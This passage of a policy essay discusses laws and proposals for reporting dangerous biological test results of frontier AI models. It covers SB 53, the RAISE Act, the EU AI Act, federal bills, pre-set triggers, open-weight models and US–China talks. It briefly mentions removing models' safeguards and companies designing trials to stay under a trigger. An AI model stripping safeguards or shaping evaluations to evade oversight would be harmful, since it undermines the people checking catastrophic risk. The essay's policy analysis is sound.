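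| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework and model reports, to the public; serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use, to the state emergency office | Model report at release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million for each violation |
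| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Similar large developers | Safety framework, to the public; incidents, to a new state office | Incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The EU AI Act does the most to get test results to officials before a release. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that level. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply. Companies that sign it must always assess four kinds of risk, one of which is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and must normally bring in outside evaluators. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show in another way that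 they comply with the Act.

An American developer that sells in Europe must therefore give European officials an assessment of biological risk, but it can choose whether to share that assessment with the US government. The Act requires European officials to protect trade secrets, and signatories have to publish only a summary, without details that would weaken their safeguards. The code also allows a company to remove anything that its own country's national security laws require it to withhold. If an American test used classified biological information, the European report could omit the most worrying result.

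The two state laws mostly concern incidents, which usually involve something that has already gone wrong. A dangerous score on a virology test is not an incident under California's law. A developer that catches a user seeking help with a weapon and bans the account before anyone is hurt probably does not have to report it either. The test results should appear in the summary that California requires at a model's release, but the state's emergency office has no power to stop that release.

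Under California law, a developer may black out parts of its public documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. California law also protects employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and their warnings could reveal a test result that the company preferred not to share.

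Illinois regulates the use of AI in hiring, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), but those rules do not address biological weapons. State AI legislation is changing quickly, and legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July 2026.

Congress could also undo much of this. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national law that would override many state AI laws. If it overrode California's and New York's reporting rules without replacing them, American developers would have no general duty under US law to report on catastrophic risks.

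### Should reporting be compulsory?

One argument for legal duties is that each voluntary scheme covers a different set of companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord, Meta signed the Accord but has no testing agreement, and Amazon has done neither. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done both and also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. None of these schemes requires them to send every serious biological result to the government.

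A legal duty would also make it easier for a company to report alarming test results. Suppose a developer finds such a result three weeks before a launch. If it reports the result and a competitor stays silent about a similar one, the developer may lose time and customers. A duty that applied to both companies would remove the advantage of staying silent.

Opponents of legal duties worry that companies would become less candid with government testers. Companies might send officials thousands of pages prepared by lawyers and test only what the law required. A legal definition can also go out of date. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is of little use for regulating small biological design tools, and developers may learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

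The government may not be ready for the reports either, because CAISI has a small budget and no permanent director. After the Fable 5 suspension, a developer might also reasonably ask for a fair process before accepting a duty to report.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the June order's voluntary access with a compulsory NSA review, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The review would cover companies that refuse to take part voluntarily. But the NSA has little expertise in biology, so the bill would need to involve other agencies to do much about biological weapons. Another Senate bill, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before release. The department's laboratories are better prepared than the NSA to run secret biological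 tests. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal law that includes evaluations of severe risks, comparable public reports and outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the plan's "list of obligations" is a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For example, companies cannot publish comparable biological scores until there are agreed tests, so a law that required audits first would produce audits that nobody could compare.

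A duty to notify has fewer prerequisites. Congress could require any developer that finds serious biological uplift to report it in general terms to one named office within a few days. It could also limit what that office may do with the report. Companies and government testers could go on sharing jailbreaks and prototypes voluntarily. The law would cover the information officials most need, without making engineers treat every conversation with a tester as a legal filing.

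### Agreeing on triggers in advance

A duty like this needs a definition of a serious result. Raj Panjabi, who led biosecurity work in the Biden White House, argues that officials should settle such definitions before an emergency. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recounts learning in 2023 that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed to sound the alarm if the virus was spreading steadily between people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found nothing unusual, and decided not to alert the president. Having a rule kept them from overreacting to two cases, though they would still have had to act on a real pandemic.

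He wants similar rules for AI, each with a specific action attached. He is looking for three signs:

| Trigger | Paired action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require an expert | Independent evaluators red-team models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of design tools add watermarks and ways to trace what the tools produce |
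| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | DNA suppliers, remotely operated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers do more screening |

These are better triggers than "a chatbot answered a dangerous question" because each would be evidence that AI was helping someone move from information to physical work. Panjabi thinks that AI crossed an important line in biology in 2026, and that no action followed because nobody had decided beforehand what to do.

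However, most of his actions are ones that governments and companies should take before the trigger. Red-teaming before release is how an evaluator would discover that a model helps beginners, but it doesn't determine what the developer should do next. A DNA supplier could tell from watermarks that AI had designed a sequence only if they were already in place, and someone using an open-source tool could remove them. Screening orders for what a sequence does avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on knowing who or what designed the sequence.

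His bird flu rule was stronger because it led to a decision. If the virus had been spreading between people, officials would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Whoever sets an AI trigger should also specify who does what, and by when.

The trigger also needs numbers. "Evidence" that a novice overcame an expert problem could describe both of the big 2026 studies of novices, although their main results were very different. For the company that makes the cheese model Juniper, a proper trigger might work as follows. If at least 30 of 100 beginners make an edible blue cheese with Juniper's help, and at least twice as many succeed as in a similar group without it, the company tells the cheese agency within three days. It then holds back any planned release for 30 days while the agency warns the suppliers of mould. The company and everyone else would know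 before the trial what a bad result would require.

An exact numerical trigger gives a company a reason to design the trial so that the result falls short of it. A company that expects 32 successes, for example, might give the beginners less time. An outside evaluator should therefore design the trial or at least approve the plan. Officials should also be free to act on unforeseen dangers that the trigger does not cover. Because trials take so long, officials might need a provisional trigger based on faster tests. Reaching it would lead only to more testing and a private warning.

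### Open-weight models and foreign developers

Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. But the White House framework covers models whose code stays private, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In August 2026 the administration was reportedly considering extending the framework to open models.

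Giving officials thirty days of early access to an open-weight model could work well, because if they found a serious danger, the developer could still hold back the parameters and offer the model only through its own service. Once the parameters are public, a duty to report misuse achieves much less, because the developer cannot see how the model is being used.

Europe's law covers the most capable open-weight models. But under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The person who makes a model dangerous may therefore have no duty to report anything, although using it to build a weapon would still be a crime.

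Another gap is the coverage of foreign developers. The American vetting would concentrate on the top models from US developers, according to a Politico report cited by Semafor. A Chinese company could decline a request from CAISI and publish its model's parameters anyway. European law applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, but fines are hard to collect from a company with no property or customers in the EU.

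Officials can test foreign open-weight models without anyone's permission. CAISI can download such a model, remove its safeguards and measure its biological capabilities in private. It can do this only after the model's release, which is too late to prevent a dangerous model from spreading, but it can still use the results to tell vaccine planners and DNA suppliers what to expect.

The existence of foreign models is a weak argument against domestic rules, because if the best American models are months ahead of foreign ones, controlling them gives defenders some time. It is a stronger reason not to rely on those rules alone.

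### What the United States and China could discuss

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, and biological threats would be a reasonable subject. Neither government can expect to control a pandemic once it starts, and neither benefits if a small group anywhere can make a pathogen with a downloaded model.

The two governments could not safely share everything, because a list of dangerous test questions or a method of getting past an American filter would help the other side's military as well as its safety officials. Each government also suspects the other of using safety talks to learn about its technology. The talks would therefore have to start with subjects that reveal little.

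DNA screening is the best candidate. ChinaTalk proposed that the two governments agree that suppliers in both countries will check orders and customers. They could test each other's suppliers with harmless sequences that should trigger an alarm, and neither would have to discuss its AI models.

They could also agree on when to warn each other, for example after the theft of a model with dangerous biological capabilities or an attempted attack that crosses a border. A warning could describe the type of danger and the countries affected without naming the method. Public health officials should be among those who receive it, because diplomats and computer security staff may not know what to do with a warning about a pathogen.

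Open-weight models would be harder to agree on, since Chinese companies have used open releases to win users around the world. Under a modest agreement, developers in both countries might run certain biological tests before publishing a model's parameters and tell their own government the results. The two governments could compare general methods, as the international network of AI institutes does, and keep their test questions secret. Neither could easily check that the other's companies had complied, but each could test the published models and complain if one was much more dangerous than promised.

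A more ambitious agreement might add little. Panjabi reports that Anthropic's chief executive urged the UN Security Council in September 2026 to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits countries from making such weapons by any method, and both the United States and China belong to it. The convention has no inspectors, so its members have no routine way of checking whether the others comply. A new ban would have the same weakness unless it included something governments could verify, such as tests of DNA suppliers.
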